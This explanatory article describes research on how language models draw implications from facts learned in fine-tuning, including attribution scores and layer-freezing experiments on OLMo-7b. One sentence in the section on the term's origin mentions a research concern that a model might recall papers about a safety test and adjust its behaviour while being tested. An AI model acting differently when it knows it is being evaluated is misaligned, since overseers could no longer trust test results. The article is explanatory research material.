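# How circuitry learned in pretraining lets language models reason from facts learned in fine-tuning

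## How a model can answer questions that follow from a newly learned fact

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Its developers first train it on trillions of tokens of general text (pretraining) and can then train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts, and sometimes the model can then answer questions that go beyond them. For example, a model fine-tuned on the sentence "John Doe lives in Tokyo" can answer "Japanese" when asked what language people speak in John Doe's city, although no fine-tuning example mentioned a language. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, which means using information learned in training to answer a question whose prompt does not contain it.

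Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, proposed an account of what happens inside a model when it successfully answers questions that follow from a newly learned fact. The paper appeared in the 2025 proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. Understanding the account requires some knowledge of the parts of the network.

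### The parts of a transformer

These models are transformers, the architecture behind OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The prompt "The people in the city John Doe is from speak" has ten tokens, with "The" at the first position and "speak" at the last. At each position, the network keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that initially represents the token there. The network then revises these vectors in a series of stages called layers. OLMo-7b, the model that Feng and colleagues studied most closely, has 32 layers.

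The running vector at a position is called the residual stream, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one stream for each token. Every layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward block), which read from the stream and add to it. Attention heads move information between positions. For instance, a head at "speak" can read the streams at "John" and "Doe" and add some of that information to the stream at "speak". A head can read only from its own position and earlier ones, and each layer has many heads running in parallel. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately and adds the result to that position's stream.

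Feng and colleagues use "component" to mean one attention head or one MLP at a given layer and token position. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition that the residual stream is the only channel between components across layers and positions. If an MLP in an early layer adds information about Tokyo to the stream at the token "Doe", a head in a later layer can pick it up because it is still in the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

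A head or an MLP processes its input according to its weights, which are numbers set during training. OLMo-7b has about seven billion weights. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) estimates that MLPs hold about two-thirds of the weights in a typical model. Training compares the model's predicted probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Fine-tuning continues this procedure on new data. The model no longer has the training sentence when someone asks it a question, so everything it has learned about John Doe is in the difference W′ − W, where W is the weights after pretraining and W′ is the weights after fine-tuning.

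### Where the term comes from

The term "out-of-context" comes from *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023). The researchers fine-tuned a model on random strings that served as aliases for famous people. The model could work out whom an alias stood for only from its training documents, not from the prompt. The researchers called this "out-of-context learning", in contrast to in-context learning, where the information is in the prompt.

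Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) defined out-of-context reasoning in *Taken out of context*. They were concerned that a model trained on papers about a safety test might recall them while taking the test and adjust its behaviour. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, including the facts that a company named Latent AI makes Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. Then they asked how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather. The correct reply is in German, but the prompt mentions neither "Pangolin" nor "German". The models failed when fine-tuning merely repeated each description. When the training set held 300 paraphrases of each description, they succeeded if the prompt named the chatbot and partly succeeded if it named only the company.

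The term has since widened. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, applies it to any conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning does not appear in the context window, the text the model takes as input. This includes arithmetic without written steps and questions that combine two facts from pretraining, though he notes that other definitions exist. Feng and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for cases where fine-tuning on a set of facts leads a model to generalise to their implications. Researchers who edit facts in models call this "ripple effects".

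### Two kinds of new fact

Feng and colleagues represent a fact as a prompt and an answer, such as ("John Doe lives in", "Tokyo"), and train the model on it. An implication has the same form, for example ("The people in the city John Doe is from speak", "Japanese"), but the model never trains on it. To answer correctly, the model has to combine the new fact with one it has already learned, that people in Tokyo speak Japanese. This inference takes two steps, or hops, from a head entity (John Doe) to a bridge entity (Tokyo), which the test prompt doesn't mention, and then to a tail entity (Japanese).

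New knowledge can enter the chain at either step. Feng and colleagues built one test set for each case:

| | First-hop update | Second-hop update |
|---|---|---|
| Fact (in training) | "[Name] lives in" → "[city]" | "The mayor of [city] is" → "[Name]" |
| Implication (test only) | "The people in the city [Name] is from speak" → "[language]" | "The mayor of the city that contains [landmark] is" → "[Name]" |
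| New step | John Doe → Tokyo | London → John Doe |
| Known step | Tokyo → Japanese | Tower Bridge → London |

Instead of John Doe, the sets use 20 invented people with ordinary English names, such as Grace Miller and Owen Foster, and 20 cities, each with a language and a landmark. Nairobi, for example, goes with Swahili and Uhuru Gardens. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the lists, and Feng and colleagues paired names with cities at random, which gives 20 facts and 20 implications per set. Some real people are surely called Grace Miller, but because the pairing is random, nothing the model associates with the name from pretraining can point systematically to the right city.

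The materials are slightly imprecise. The facts are about where a person lives, while the questions are about where the person is from, and the list places the Great Pyramid of Giza in Cairo. If anything, these flaws make the implications harder to infer correctly.

A more important difference is in the answers. The right answers in the first-hop set are languages, and no language appears in the fine-tuning data. The right answers in the second-hop set are the same 20 names that the model has just learned to produce after "The mayor of". A model might therefore learn to answer every question about mayors with one of those names, without any inference, and the test must not give such a model a good score.

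### Scoring by rank

The score that Feng and colleagues use does have this property. Take the question about John Doe's language. The model gives some probability to each of the 20 languages that are a right answer somewhere in the set. Sort the languages from most to least probable, and the rank of "Japanese" is its place in that order, counted from 0. The mean rank is the average over all the questions, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. A model that guesses is equally likely to put the right answer in any place from 0 to 19, and its expected rank is

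(0 + 1 + 2 + … + 19) / 20 = 190 / 20 = 9.5.

A model with a fixed order of preference gets the same figure. Suppose it always puts English first and Amharic last, whoever the question is about. Each language is the right answer to exactly one question, so the right answers take the ranks 0 to 19 once each, and the mean is again 9.5. The model that has merely learned to name one of 20 people as mayor gains nothing either. Only by tying a particular landmark to a particular name can it do reliably better than chance. (Independent guesses on 20 questions would scatter around 9.5 with a standard deviation of about 1.3, so a mean rank of 8.5 would mean little.)

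Rank is also a lenient measure because rank 0 means only that the model assigns "Japanese" a higher probability than the 19 other languages. A word outside the list may be more probable.

### What the model learned

For their main experiments, Feng and colleagues used the OLMo-7b-0424 checkpoint from step 477,000 of pretraining. It is the last checkpoint before the final annealing phase, in which the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) decays to zero. They fine-tuned it with the Adam optimiser for 8 epochs (passes through the facts), at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and a batch size of 8. With 20 facts, this takes at most 24 weight updates.

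Feng and colleagues computed the loss only on the answer tokens, so training pushed the model to predict "Tokyo" after "John Doe lives in" but not to predict the words of the prompt. They also froze the embedding and unembedding layers, which turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, so the new facts had to go into the attention heads and MLPs.

Before fine-tuning, the model performed at chance on both sets. Its mean rank was 9.20 for the first-hop facts and 9.25 for their implications, and 9.10 for the second-hop facts and 9.50 for theirs. Fine-tuning brought the facts in both sets to 0.00, as expected, since the model trained on them. The first-hop implications also reached 0.00, so the model ranked the right language first for all 20 people. The second-hop implications fell to 1.80, which is far better than chance, but the model could have reached that average by ranking the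 right name second or third for every landmark, or by ranking it first for most and far down for a few.

One sentence per fact was enough here, while Berglund and colleagues needed hundreds of paraphrases, but the tasks are hardly comparable. Their chatbot test required the model to act on a description in free text, whereas here it only has to rank the right word above 19 others.

The result also depends on the learning rate. At 1 × 10⁻⁵ the model appeared to learn the facts just as completely as at 3 × 10⁻⁶, but the implications ended at a significantly worse mean rank. So a model can learn a fact well enough to repeat it and still be poor at using it. Llama 3-8b, Gemma 2-9b and Qwen 2-7b, three other models of similar size, needed different learning rates to show the effect. All three could handle the first-hop implications at some setting. They did worse on the second-hop implications,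 though the mean rank still fell clearly in every run.

### A simpler inference that fails

Models cannot draw some implications of a newly learned fact at all. The best-known case is reversing the fact, which looks easier than either of these chains. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented statements such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave the right name 96.7% of the time when prompted with the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when prompted with the name. When the training statements put the name first, accuracy was 50.0% in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse.

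For the facts with the name first, the correct name was no more probable, given the description, than a random name from the training set, so even a more lenient score based on rank would have found nothing. Yet a model can infer "B is A" when "A is B" is in its prompt, so the problem is in how training on the sentence changes the weights. Changing the training data does help. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) greatly improved performance on reversed questions by training on each text both forwards and backwards, with names kept intact.

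Unlike the questions in this failure, both of Feng and colleagues' test sets use the new fact in the direction in which the model learned it. The question about John Doe's language requires going from John Doe to Tokyo, and the question about Tower Bridge requires going from London to John Doe, both as in training. Neither set asks who lives in Tokyo. Logical difficulty cannot explain why the model succeeds in one case and fails in the other, since "B is A" follows from "A is B" more directly than a language follows from an address. A likelier explanation is that fine-tuning stores an association that only certain inputs can trigger, and that only some questions lead the network to produce such an input.

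Feng and colleagues describe out-of-context reasoning as a communication problem in which fine-tuning is the sender, the change in the weights is the channel, and the model's computation on a later question is the receiver. An account of this reasoning has to explain how fine-tuning writes a fact into the weights and how a differently worded prompt reads it back. They explain both by assigning components the roles of storing, querying and processing. The account also has to explain why the writing and the reading match. Fine-tuning on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" adjusts the weights only to make "Tokyo" more probable after "John Doe lives in", without regard to a later question about languages, so the account must explain how the model came to have circuitry that can use the change.

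## Three roles: storing, querying and processing a new fact

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt propose that a model answers a question like the one about John Doe's language through "extractive structures", which consist of three kinds of components. Informative components store the new fact as a change in their weights. Upstream components turn the prompt into the input that makes the informative components return the fact, and downstream components turn the returned fact into an answer.

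In the prompt "The people in the city John Doe is from speak", upstream components in the early layers combine the tokens "John" and "Doe" into a vector that represents one person. An MLP whose weights changed in fine-tuning receives this vector and adds information about Tokyo to the residual stream at "Doe". Tokyo is the bridge entity, and the model represents it only as part of a vector. The downstream components are later attention heads, which copy the information about Tokyo to the last token, "speak", and MLPs there, which use it to make "Japanese" more probable.

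Only the step from John Doe to Tokyo is new to the model. In pretraining, it was trained on many texts about people with two-word names, and it learned which languages people speak in which cities. So pretraining builds the upstream and downstream components, and fine-tuning adds the new fact to the informative components, which are ordinary MLPs and attention heads already present in the pretrained model. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of all the components, but on this account only the changes in the informative components matter for the implication.

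### Why a stored fact needs a query

A changed weight has no effect by itself. Feng and colleagues note that weight changes are often low-rank, which means that they alter a component's output only for inputs that point in certain directions. A simplified component shows why. Suppose it multiplies its input vector z by a matrix. One step of plain gradient descent on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" adds to that matrix the product a·bᵀ, where b is the input that the component received during this training step and a is the direction in which training pushes its output. When the component later receives some other input z, its output changes by

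a · (b·z).

If z points the same way as b, the component adds the full push towards Tokyo. If z is at right angles to b, the weight change has no effect, even though the fact is still in the weights.

This is only a rough picture, because real MLPs are not linear and the Adam optimiser rescales each step. But it explains why the early layers must produce a vector at "Doe" that resembles the one they produced during training, even though the question about languages is worded differently from the training sentence.

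### Three scores

Feng and colleagues define a score for each role to find out which components play it. All three scores compare values of a reward R, the log-probability that the model assigns to the first token of the right answer. The first token is enough because no two answers in a set begin with the same token.

Fix one component, and let z be its input, W_C its weights and y = f(z, W_C) its output. Let W_late be the weights of all later components. Symbols without a prime refer to the pretrained model and symbols with a prime to the fine-tuned model, so z′ is the input that the component receives after fine-tuning. R[v ← v′] is the reward after someone replaces v with v′ in the pretrained model and recomputes everything that depends on it. (A layer's MLP uses the same weights at every token, but a component belongs to one token, so replacing W_C affects the computation at that token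 only.)

The informative score is the gain from giving one component its fine-tuned weights while all the others keep their pretrained weights:

I = R[W_C ← W_C′] − R

If an MLP stores John Doe's city, this swap should make "Japanese" more probable, because the pretrained model already has the components that query the MLP and process its output.

The downstream score is the gain from giving the component its new input while it keeps its old weights:

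D = R[y ← f(z′, W_C)] − R

The new input z′ includes whatever the fine-tuned earlier layers add to the residual stream, such as information about Tokyo. Keeping W_C at its old value excludes anything the component itself learned in fine-tuning. Later layers still read the old z from the stream, so the effect attributed to a component does not include information that bypasses it.

The informative score I and the downstream score D are closely related. A component's weights can affect the reward only through its output y, so swapping the weights is the same as replacing y with f(z, W_C′). I therefore combines the old input with new weights, while D combines a new input with the old weights.

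An upstream component may have neither new weights nor a new input. What fine-tuning changes is how much the later layers depend on its output. A standard way to measure a component's importance is to replace its output with a constant ȳ and see how much reward the model loses, which is R − R[y ← ȳ]. The upstream score is the importance of the component when the later layers have their fine-tuned weights, minus its importance when they have their pretrained weights:

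U = (R[W_late ← W_late′] − R[W_late ← W_late′, y ← ȳ]) − (R − R[y ← ȳ])

Without the subtraction, the score would also be high for components needed for any English sentence. The difference measures only the importance a component gains once the later layers contain the fact.

Feng and colleagues set the constant ȳ to the component's average output over all the prompts in the set, which is called mean ablation. Names and landmarks differ in length, so the researchers keep only the last two tokens of each to line the prompts up. The 20 prompts in a set share every word except the name or landmark, so the average preserves what the prompts have in common and removes what is specific to John Doe.

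This choice limits what the upstream score can detect. The tokens "The people in the city" come before the name and are identical in all 20 prompts, so every component at those tokens has the same output in every prompt. That makes y equal to ȳ and the upstream score exactly 0. A component at the last token that detects that the question is about a language also scores 0 if its output is the same for all 20 people, even though the model may be unable to answer without it.

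### A chain of three multiplications

The smallest example in which all three scores make sense is a chain of three components that each multiply their input by a single number. The input x goes to u, the output of u goes to w, and the output of w goes to d. The reward is the final output:

R = d·w·u·x

Let x = u = d = 1, and let fine-tuning move w from 0 to 1. The reward rises from 0 to 1. For the upstream score, let the constant ȳ be 0.

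Swapping in the fine-tuned value of w raises the reward by 1, so w has an informative score of 1. It has no downstream score because its input is 1 both before and after fine-tuning, and no upstream score because d, the only later component, has not changed.

The weight of d is also the same before and after, so its informative score is 0, but its input rises from 0 to 1. Feeding d the new input raises the reward by 1, so its downstream score is 1. Nothing comes after d, so it cannot be upstream.

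The weight and input of u don't change, so u has no informative or downstream score. In the pretrained chain, setting u's output to 0 doesn't lower the reward, which is already 0. Once w is 1, setting u's output to 0 lowers the reward from 1 to 0, so u has an upstream score of 1 − 0 = 1.

| Score | u | w | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Informative | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Downstream | 0 | 0 | 1 |

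These roles depend on where the new fact enters the chain. If w starts at 1 and fine-tuning instead moves d from 0 to 1, then d is informative and both u and w are upstream. This is what happens when fine-tuning updates the second hop. For example, if the new fact is about London's mayor, the components that get from Tower Bridge to London are upstream of where that fact is stored.

Now let both w and d start at 0, and let fine-tuning move both to 1. The reward again rises from 0 to 1, but swapping in the new w gives 0·1·1·1 = 0, and swapping in the new d gives 1·0·1·1 = 0. Both informative scores are 0. The downstream score of d is 0 as well, since its new input meets its old weight of 0. Swapping one component at a time has missed the whole change. With x = u = 1, the arithmetic is

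change in d·w = d·Δw + w·Δd + Δw·Δd = 0 + 0 + 1,

where d and w are the starting values. All of the gain is in the product Δw·Δd, which belongs to neither component alone.

The upstream score of u is still 1, because the formula for that score sets both w and d to their fine-tuned values at once. The scores alone would show a component that sends a query but none that stores an answer.

Less extreme cases lie in between. If d starts at 0.5 and moves to 1, w has an informative score of 0.5, and the other half of the gain can't be attributed to any single component. In the experiments with John Doe, the model already learned in pretraining that people in Tokyo speak Japanese, so d should start closer to 1 than to 0. The scores are less suited to a model that learns both facts in the same training run.

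### Replacing the interventions with gradients

Computing these scores exactly would take at least one run of the model for each component. A ten-token prompt has 320 MLP components in OLMo-7b (32 layers times 10 tokens), even before counting the attention heads. Feng and colleagues therefore use a linear approximation. For any quantity v inside the network,

R[v ← v₁] − R[v ← v₂] ≈ (∂R/∂v)·(v₁ − v₂).

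The derivative ∂R/∂v is the rate at which the reward changes as v changes slightly. A single backward pass, the same procedure that computes weight adjustments in training, gives this derivative for every component at once. Write g for ∂R/∂y, the sensitivity of the reward to the component's output. The scores become

I ≈ (∂R/∂W_C)·(W_C′ − W_C)

D ≈ g·(f(z′, W_C) − y)

U ≈ (g[W_late ← W_late′] − g)·(y − ȳ)

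In the chain of multiplications, these formulas give exactly the same values as the interventions, because the reward is linear in each weight and each output when only that one is changed. The failure when both w and d start at 0 therefore doesn't come from the linear approximation, since exact swaps of one component also miss the change.

The three linearized scores also have a common origin. The importance of a component, R − R[y ← ȳ], is approximately g·(f(z, W_C) − ȳ). Suppose fine-tuning changes all the weights by a small amount, and write δ for the resulting change in each quantity. By the product rule, the importance changes by

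δg·(y − ȳ) + g·(∂f/∂W_C)·δW_C + g·(∂f/∂z)·δz.

To first order, the part with δW_C is the informative score and the part with δz is the downstream score. The part with δg, which describes a change in how the later layers respond to the component's output, is nearly the upstream score. Feng and colleagues expect the three scores to be comparable in size because all three parts are changes in a single quantity.

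The upstream part is only nearly the upstream score because g can change for several reasons:

δg = (∂g/∂W_late)·δW_late + (∂g/∂z)·δz + (∂g/∂y)·δy

The upstream score should contain only the effect of the new later weights, δW_late. But the later layers may also respond differently to y because y or the rest of the stream has changed. *How do language models generalize to implications of facts*, an earlier draft, equated the whole δg part with the upstream score, but the published version separates the two.

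The distinction matters in practice because the narrower quantity is expensive. To compute g[W_late ← W_late′], one has to hold a component's output at its old value and rerun all the later layers with new weights, and then do the same for every other component. Feng and colleagues instead compute a surrogate,

U* = (g′ − g)·(y − ȳ),

where g′ is the sensitivity in the fully fine-tuned model. One forward pass (an ordinary run of the model) and one backward pass on the new weights give g′ for every component.

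| Quantity | Passes for all components on a prompt |
|---|---|
| Informative score | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Downstream score | 3 forward, 1 backward |
| Upstream surrogate | 2 forward, 2 backward, and a final step that costs about as much as another forward pass |

The downstream score requires one forward pass with the pretrained weights, one with the fine-tuned weights, and a third to feed each component's new input through its pretrained weights.

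The surrogate can differ from the score it replaces. For example, the last MLP in the network has a true upstream score of 0, because no later component has weights that fine-tuning could change and the unembedding layer stays frozen. Its surrogate is usually not 0, because the sensitivity of a log-probability depends on how probable the answer already is, and fine-tuning has changed that probability through other components. High surrogate values are therefore weaker evidence of an upstream role in late layers than in early layers, which have most of the network after them.

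In the chain with w and d both starting at 0, the surrogate for u is 1, the same as the exact upstream score. The strict first-order term (∂g/∂W_late)·δW_late is 0, because g equals d·w for u, and a small change in either factor leaves the product at 0 while the other factor is 0. So the scores are first-order parts of one quantity only for small changes, whereas U* compares two complete models.

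### How far a gradient estimate can be off

The choice of reward alone can produce a large error in a linear estimate. Suppose a component's new output raises the log-odds of "Japanese" from −3 to 3, which takes its probability from about 5% to about 95%. The log-probability rises by exactly 3. At the starting point, it rises by 0.95 for each unit of log-odds, so a linear estimate gives a gain of 0.95 × 6 = 5.7. At the end point the rate is 0.05, which gives a gain of about 0.3. Feng and colleagues evaluate the informative and downstream scores at the pretrained model, where this kind of error exaggerates the effect. Their surrogate also uses the gradient at the fine-tuned model, and this gradient shrinks towards 0 as that model's probability for the answer approaches 1.

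Interpretability researchers have compared such estimates with exact measurements in a related setting. Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt and measures how the model's prediction changes. Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate that change. For connections between components, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found a fairly weak correlation between the estimated and measured effects (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice as large as the measured effects.

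Gradients can also miss an important component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two causes in *AtP*. First, if an attention head already places almost all of its attention on one token, a tiny change to its input barely changes where it attends, although a large change could redirect its attention entirely. Second, if a component has strong positive and negative effects on the answer through different paths, the gradients can cancel even though the real effects do not.

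It is hard to tell from a component itself whether its estimate is reliable. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, wrote the error as

½·δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder,

where δ is now the change in the component's activation and H contains the second derivatives of the model's output score. The matrix H describes how the rest of the network bends the effect of the change. Across three model families, this network-level curvature was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Zhang and Wang propose dividing the size of ½·δᵀHδ by the size of the gradient estimate. A ratio near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. Adding the omitted term to the estimate costs about three times as much as one backward pass, so it would be feasible for models of the size that Feng, Russell and Steinhardt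 used.

The score maps for OLMo-7b are averages over 20 prompts, but this does not solve the problem. Averaging reduces random errors, but Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that a component's error tends to have the same sign from prompt to prompt. In their GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. When they measured some effects exactly and used these to correct the rest, the error in the averaged effects fell by 75% to 79% on a task of completing factual statements.

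These results apply quite directly to the downstream score, which replaces one activation with another. They also apply to the informative score, because swapping a component's weights is equivalent to replacing its output, but there the gradient must also approximate how the component responds to its new weights. Fine-tuning barely changes individual weights, which favours the approximation. With at most 24 Adam steps at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a weight moves by roughly 7 × 10⁻⁵ at most. But billions of these changes together take the right answer from chance to first place, and their combined effect on a late component's input may be large.

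The broad pattern in a map, such as whether high scores fall in the early or late layers, is probably more reliable than the exact score for any one head or MLP.

### What even exact scores would leave open

Even with corrected gradients, scoring each component separately would still miss components that matter only in combination. Zhang and Wang note that replacing several activations together adds a term δᵢᵀH_ijδⱼ for each pair of components, which separate scores omit. The product Δw·Δd is one such term. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that even when components are scored accurately in isolation, a circuit assembled from them may not reproduce the model's behaviour.

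Another approach swaps in several components at once. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) describes a method that runs a model with fine-tuned weights for chosen components at chosen tokens and pretrained weights everywhere else, to find a subset sufficient to reproduce the fine-tuned model's output. In the chain where w and d both start at 0, this search would find the pair, since swapping in both gives the full reward of 1.

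The scores also measure something slightly different from success on the test, because the reward, unlike the mean rank, does not compare the right answer with the 19 alternatives. A weight change that made all 20 names more probable after any question about a mayor would have a positive informative score but would not improve the mean rank. Fine-tuning on the second-hop facts could well cause such a change. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in their own experiments by scoring the difference between the right answer and a wrong one.

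A high score is also not enough to determine what a component does. A head that only carries information about Tokyo from "Doe" to "speak" and an MLP that converts Tokyo into Japanese can both have high downstream scores. Telling them apart requires knowing their position in the network or running further experiments. A component's role is also specific to one weight change and one set of prompts. The MLPs that store John Doe's city in one experiment may be upstream components in another. Feng and colleagues later apply the informative score to a weight change transplanted between models.

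Feng and colleagues also check the informative score more directly, without gradients. They fine-tune the whole model, reset a block of layers to its pretrained weights, and measure the mean rank again. If the scores have located the fact correctly, resetting the high-scoring layers should make the model much worse at the implications, and resetting the others should do little harm. Changing many components together avoids the problem of isolated swaps, and using the rank avoids the problem of a shift towards all 20 names. However, the test shows which weight changes are necessary, not which are sufficient. When w and d both move from 0 to 1, resetting either one removes the entire reward, so each looks fully responsible even though neither produces any reward alone.

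## Which layers store a new fact, and which answers each supports

In OLMo-7b, the layers that store a new fact largely determine what the model can infer from it. Changes in the early and middle layers let the model use the fact as the first step of a two-step inference, and changes in the late layers let it use the fact as the second step.

### Score maps for the two kinds of update

Feng and colleagues computed their scores with a prediction in hand. Earlier work had suggested that models answer two-step questions by latent two-hop recall. On this view, one group of components gets from the head entity to the bridge entity and a second group gets from the bridge to the tail. If fine-tuned facts rely on the same two groups, the role of each group should depend on which step is new. The score maps fit this prediction:

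| | MLPs in early and middle layers, at the name or landmark | Late layers, at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| First-hop update (John Doe → Tokyo is new) | Informative | Downstream |
| Second-hop update (London → John Doe is new) | Upstream | Informative |

In the prompt "The people in the city John Doe is from speak", the informative scores are high in the early-middle MLPs at "John" and "Doe". The downstream scores are high in the late MLPs and attention heads at "speak". In "The mayor of the city that contains Tower Bridge is", the early and middle MLPs at "Tower" and "Bridge" have high upstream scores, and the late MLPs at "is" have high informative scores. (One caption in the paper puts the components at the last token in the early-middle layers, but the text puts them late, and the freezing experiment below agrees with the text.)

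So the MLPs at the head entity store the fact when the first step is new and help query it when the second step is new. This agreement across two fine-tuning runs is better evidence than either map alone, because errors in the gradient estimates would have to inflate two different scores at the same place. The surrogate for the upstream score is also most reliable in the part of the network where that score is high.

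However, the maps cannot distinguish individual attention heads, because the researchers added up the scores of all the heads that write to the same position.

In both test sets, the late attention heads at the last token also have some informative score. This is less expected, because earlier studies tended to treat MLPs as storing facts and attention heads as moving information between tokens. But a head has weights that determine where it attends and weights that determine what it copies, and fine-tuning can change both. In principle, a head at "speak" that reads the vector for John Doe could add some information about Tokyo by itself.

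### Two-step recall in unmodified models

Two 2024 studies cited by Feng and colleagues, one by Yang and colleagues and one by Biran and colleagues, had already found the two groups in much the same places in models that had not learned any new facts. Both placed the first step in the early-middle layers at the last token of the head entity, and the second step in the late layers at the last token of the prompt. The OLMo maps differ in that both "John" and "Doe" store some of the fact.

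Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, examined the second step more closely in GPT-J, an older model with six billion weights. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's unembedding layer to an intermediate vector to get a score for each word. At the last token of two-step questions, information about the bridge entity peaked in layers 15 to 17, and information about the answer in layers 21 to 24. The earlier peak was absent when the question named the bridge entity outright.

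To check that the model uses this information, they altered the vector at the last token to suppress the words for the bridge entity. Doing this in layers 17 to 19 made the right answer less probable, but suppressing an unrelated word had no significant effect in any layer. The same intervention on the MLPs' outputs had an effect in layers 17 to 21. They concluded that a model looks up a fact in shallow MLPs when the question names the subject, and in deeper MLPs at the last token when it has to infer the subject first.

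A model may therefore need to store the same fact in two places. A well-known fact appears in many contexts during pretraining, so the model has many chances to store it in both. Fine-tuning on a single sentence provides much less variety, so a new fact may not be stored in both.

### Freezing layers during fine-tuning

Nothing in "The mayor of London is John Doe" determines whether a later question will use the fact as a first or a second step. Feng and colleagues therefore expected fine-tuning to store facts in early and late layers alike. To find out which layers support which implications, they repeated the fine-tuning with some layers frozen at their pretrained weights, so that only the other layers could learn. They froze either the first 24 of the 32 layers or the last 8. The table gives the resulting mean ranks, where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 9.5:

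| Frozen during fine-tuning | First-hop facts | First-hop implications | Second-hop facts | Second-hop implications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 layers | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 layers | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

The model still learned the facts perfectly with either the first 24 layers or the last 8 frozen, so either block can store them. But freezing the first 24 layers prevented the model from drawing most first-hop implications, and freezing the last 8 prevented it from drawing most second-hop implications.

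This is likely because a transformer runs its layers in a fixed order, so a vector cannot go back to a layer it has passed. Suppose only the last 8 layers have learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo. When the question is about his language, these layers may produce information about Tokyo at the last token, but few or no layers remain to turn Tokyo into Japanese.

Now suppose only the first 24 layers have learned that John Doe is the mayor of London. The training prompt contained the word "London", so these layers could learn to add information about John Doe at that token. The question about Tower Bridge doesn't contain "London", so the model has to infer the city from the landmark and move the result to the last token. By then, the vector at the last token has already passed through many of the layers that store the new fact.

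The scores of 6.50 and 6.60 are still a little more than two standard deviations better than guessing, so the wrong block may support a few of the implications. The boundary at layer 24 is approximate, and some useful components may lie on the other side of it.

Freezing the first 24 layers, three-quarters of the model's total, improved one result. The mean rank of the second-hop implications fell from 1.80 to 0.50, where lower is better.

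### Resetting layers afterwards

Freezing shows where a fact can go. It doesn't show where ordinary fine-tuning puts the fact, because a model that cannot change its early layers has to use the late ones. To find that out, Feng and colleagues used the reset test mentioned earlier, in which all the layers train together and one block then gets its pretrained weights back:

| Reset after fine-tuning | First-hop facts | First-hop implications | Second-hop facts | Second-hop implications |
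|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 layers | 5.10 | 8.40 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| Last 8 layers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.30 |

The implications show the same division between early and late layers. Because the two blocks make up the whole network, resetting one is the same as keeping only the changes in the other. The changes in the first 24 layers are enough for the first-hop implications, and the model fails on these without them. The changes in the last 8 layers are likewise necessary for the second-hop implications, and enough to reach the mean rank of 1.80 that full fine-tuning achieves. If the two blocks had worked only in combination, like w and d in the chain of multiplications, either reset would have ruined both kinds of implication.

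The facts themselves depend more on the first 24 layers than on the last 8. Resetting the last 8 hardly affects them, while resetting the first 24 raises their mean rank to 5.10 for first-hop facts and 0.95 for second-hop facts. Ordinary fine-tuning thus leaves a nearly complete copy of the facts in the first 24 layers. The copy in the last 8 is less complete, especially for the facts about where people live.

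Feng and colleagues conclude that the model stores facts across all layers but disproportionately in the early-middle ones. However, the early block has three times as many layers as the late one, so these figures do not show that a typical early layer stores more than a typical late layer.

The two experiments together also suggest that freezing the first 24 layers helped with the second-hop implications by forcing the late layers to learn more. Removing the early layers' changes after training did not help (the mean rank went from 1.80 to 1.85), so those changes probably had not interfered with the inference. When all the layers train together, the early ones help to make the right name probable. This lowers the loss, which weakens the training signal for the late layers to store the same fact.

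Both experiments changed whole layers, including their MLPs and attention heads, at every token. The results support what the score maps show about which layers matter, but they cannot confirm which tokens matter or what the MLPs and attention heads each contribute.

### Other learning rates and other models

All these results come from OLMo-7b at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned the model at three other rates between 1 × 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁵, for 4, 8, 12 or 16 epochs, with five random seeds for each setting.

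The layer experiments suggest that implications may be poorer at 1 × 10⁻⁵ because the higher learning rate stores more of each fact in layers where the model can't use it to answer the questions. But this is only a guess, since the researchers report no freezing or resetting at that rate. The higher rate could equally have damaged the circuitry that queries the fact.

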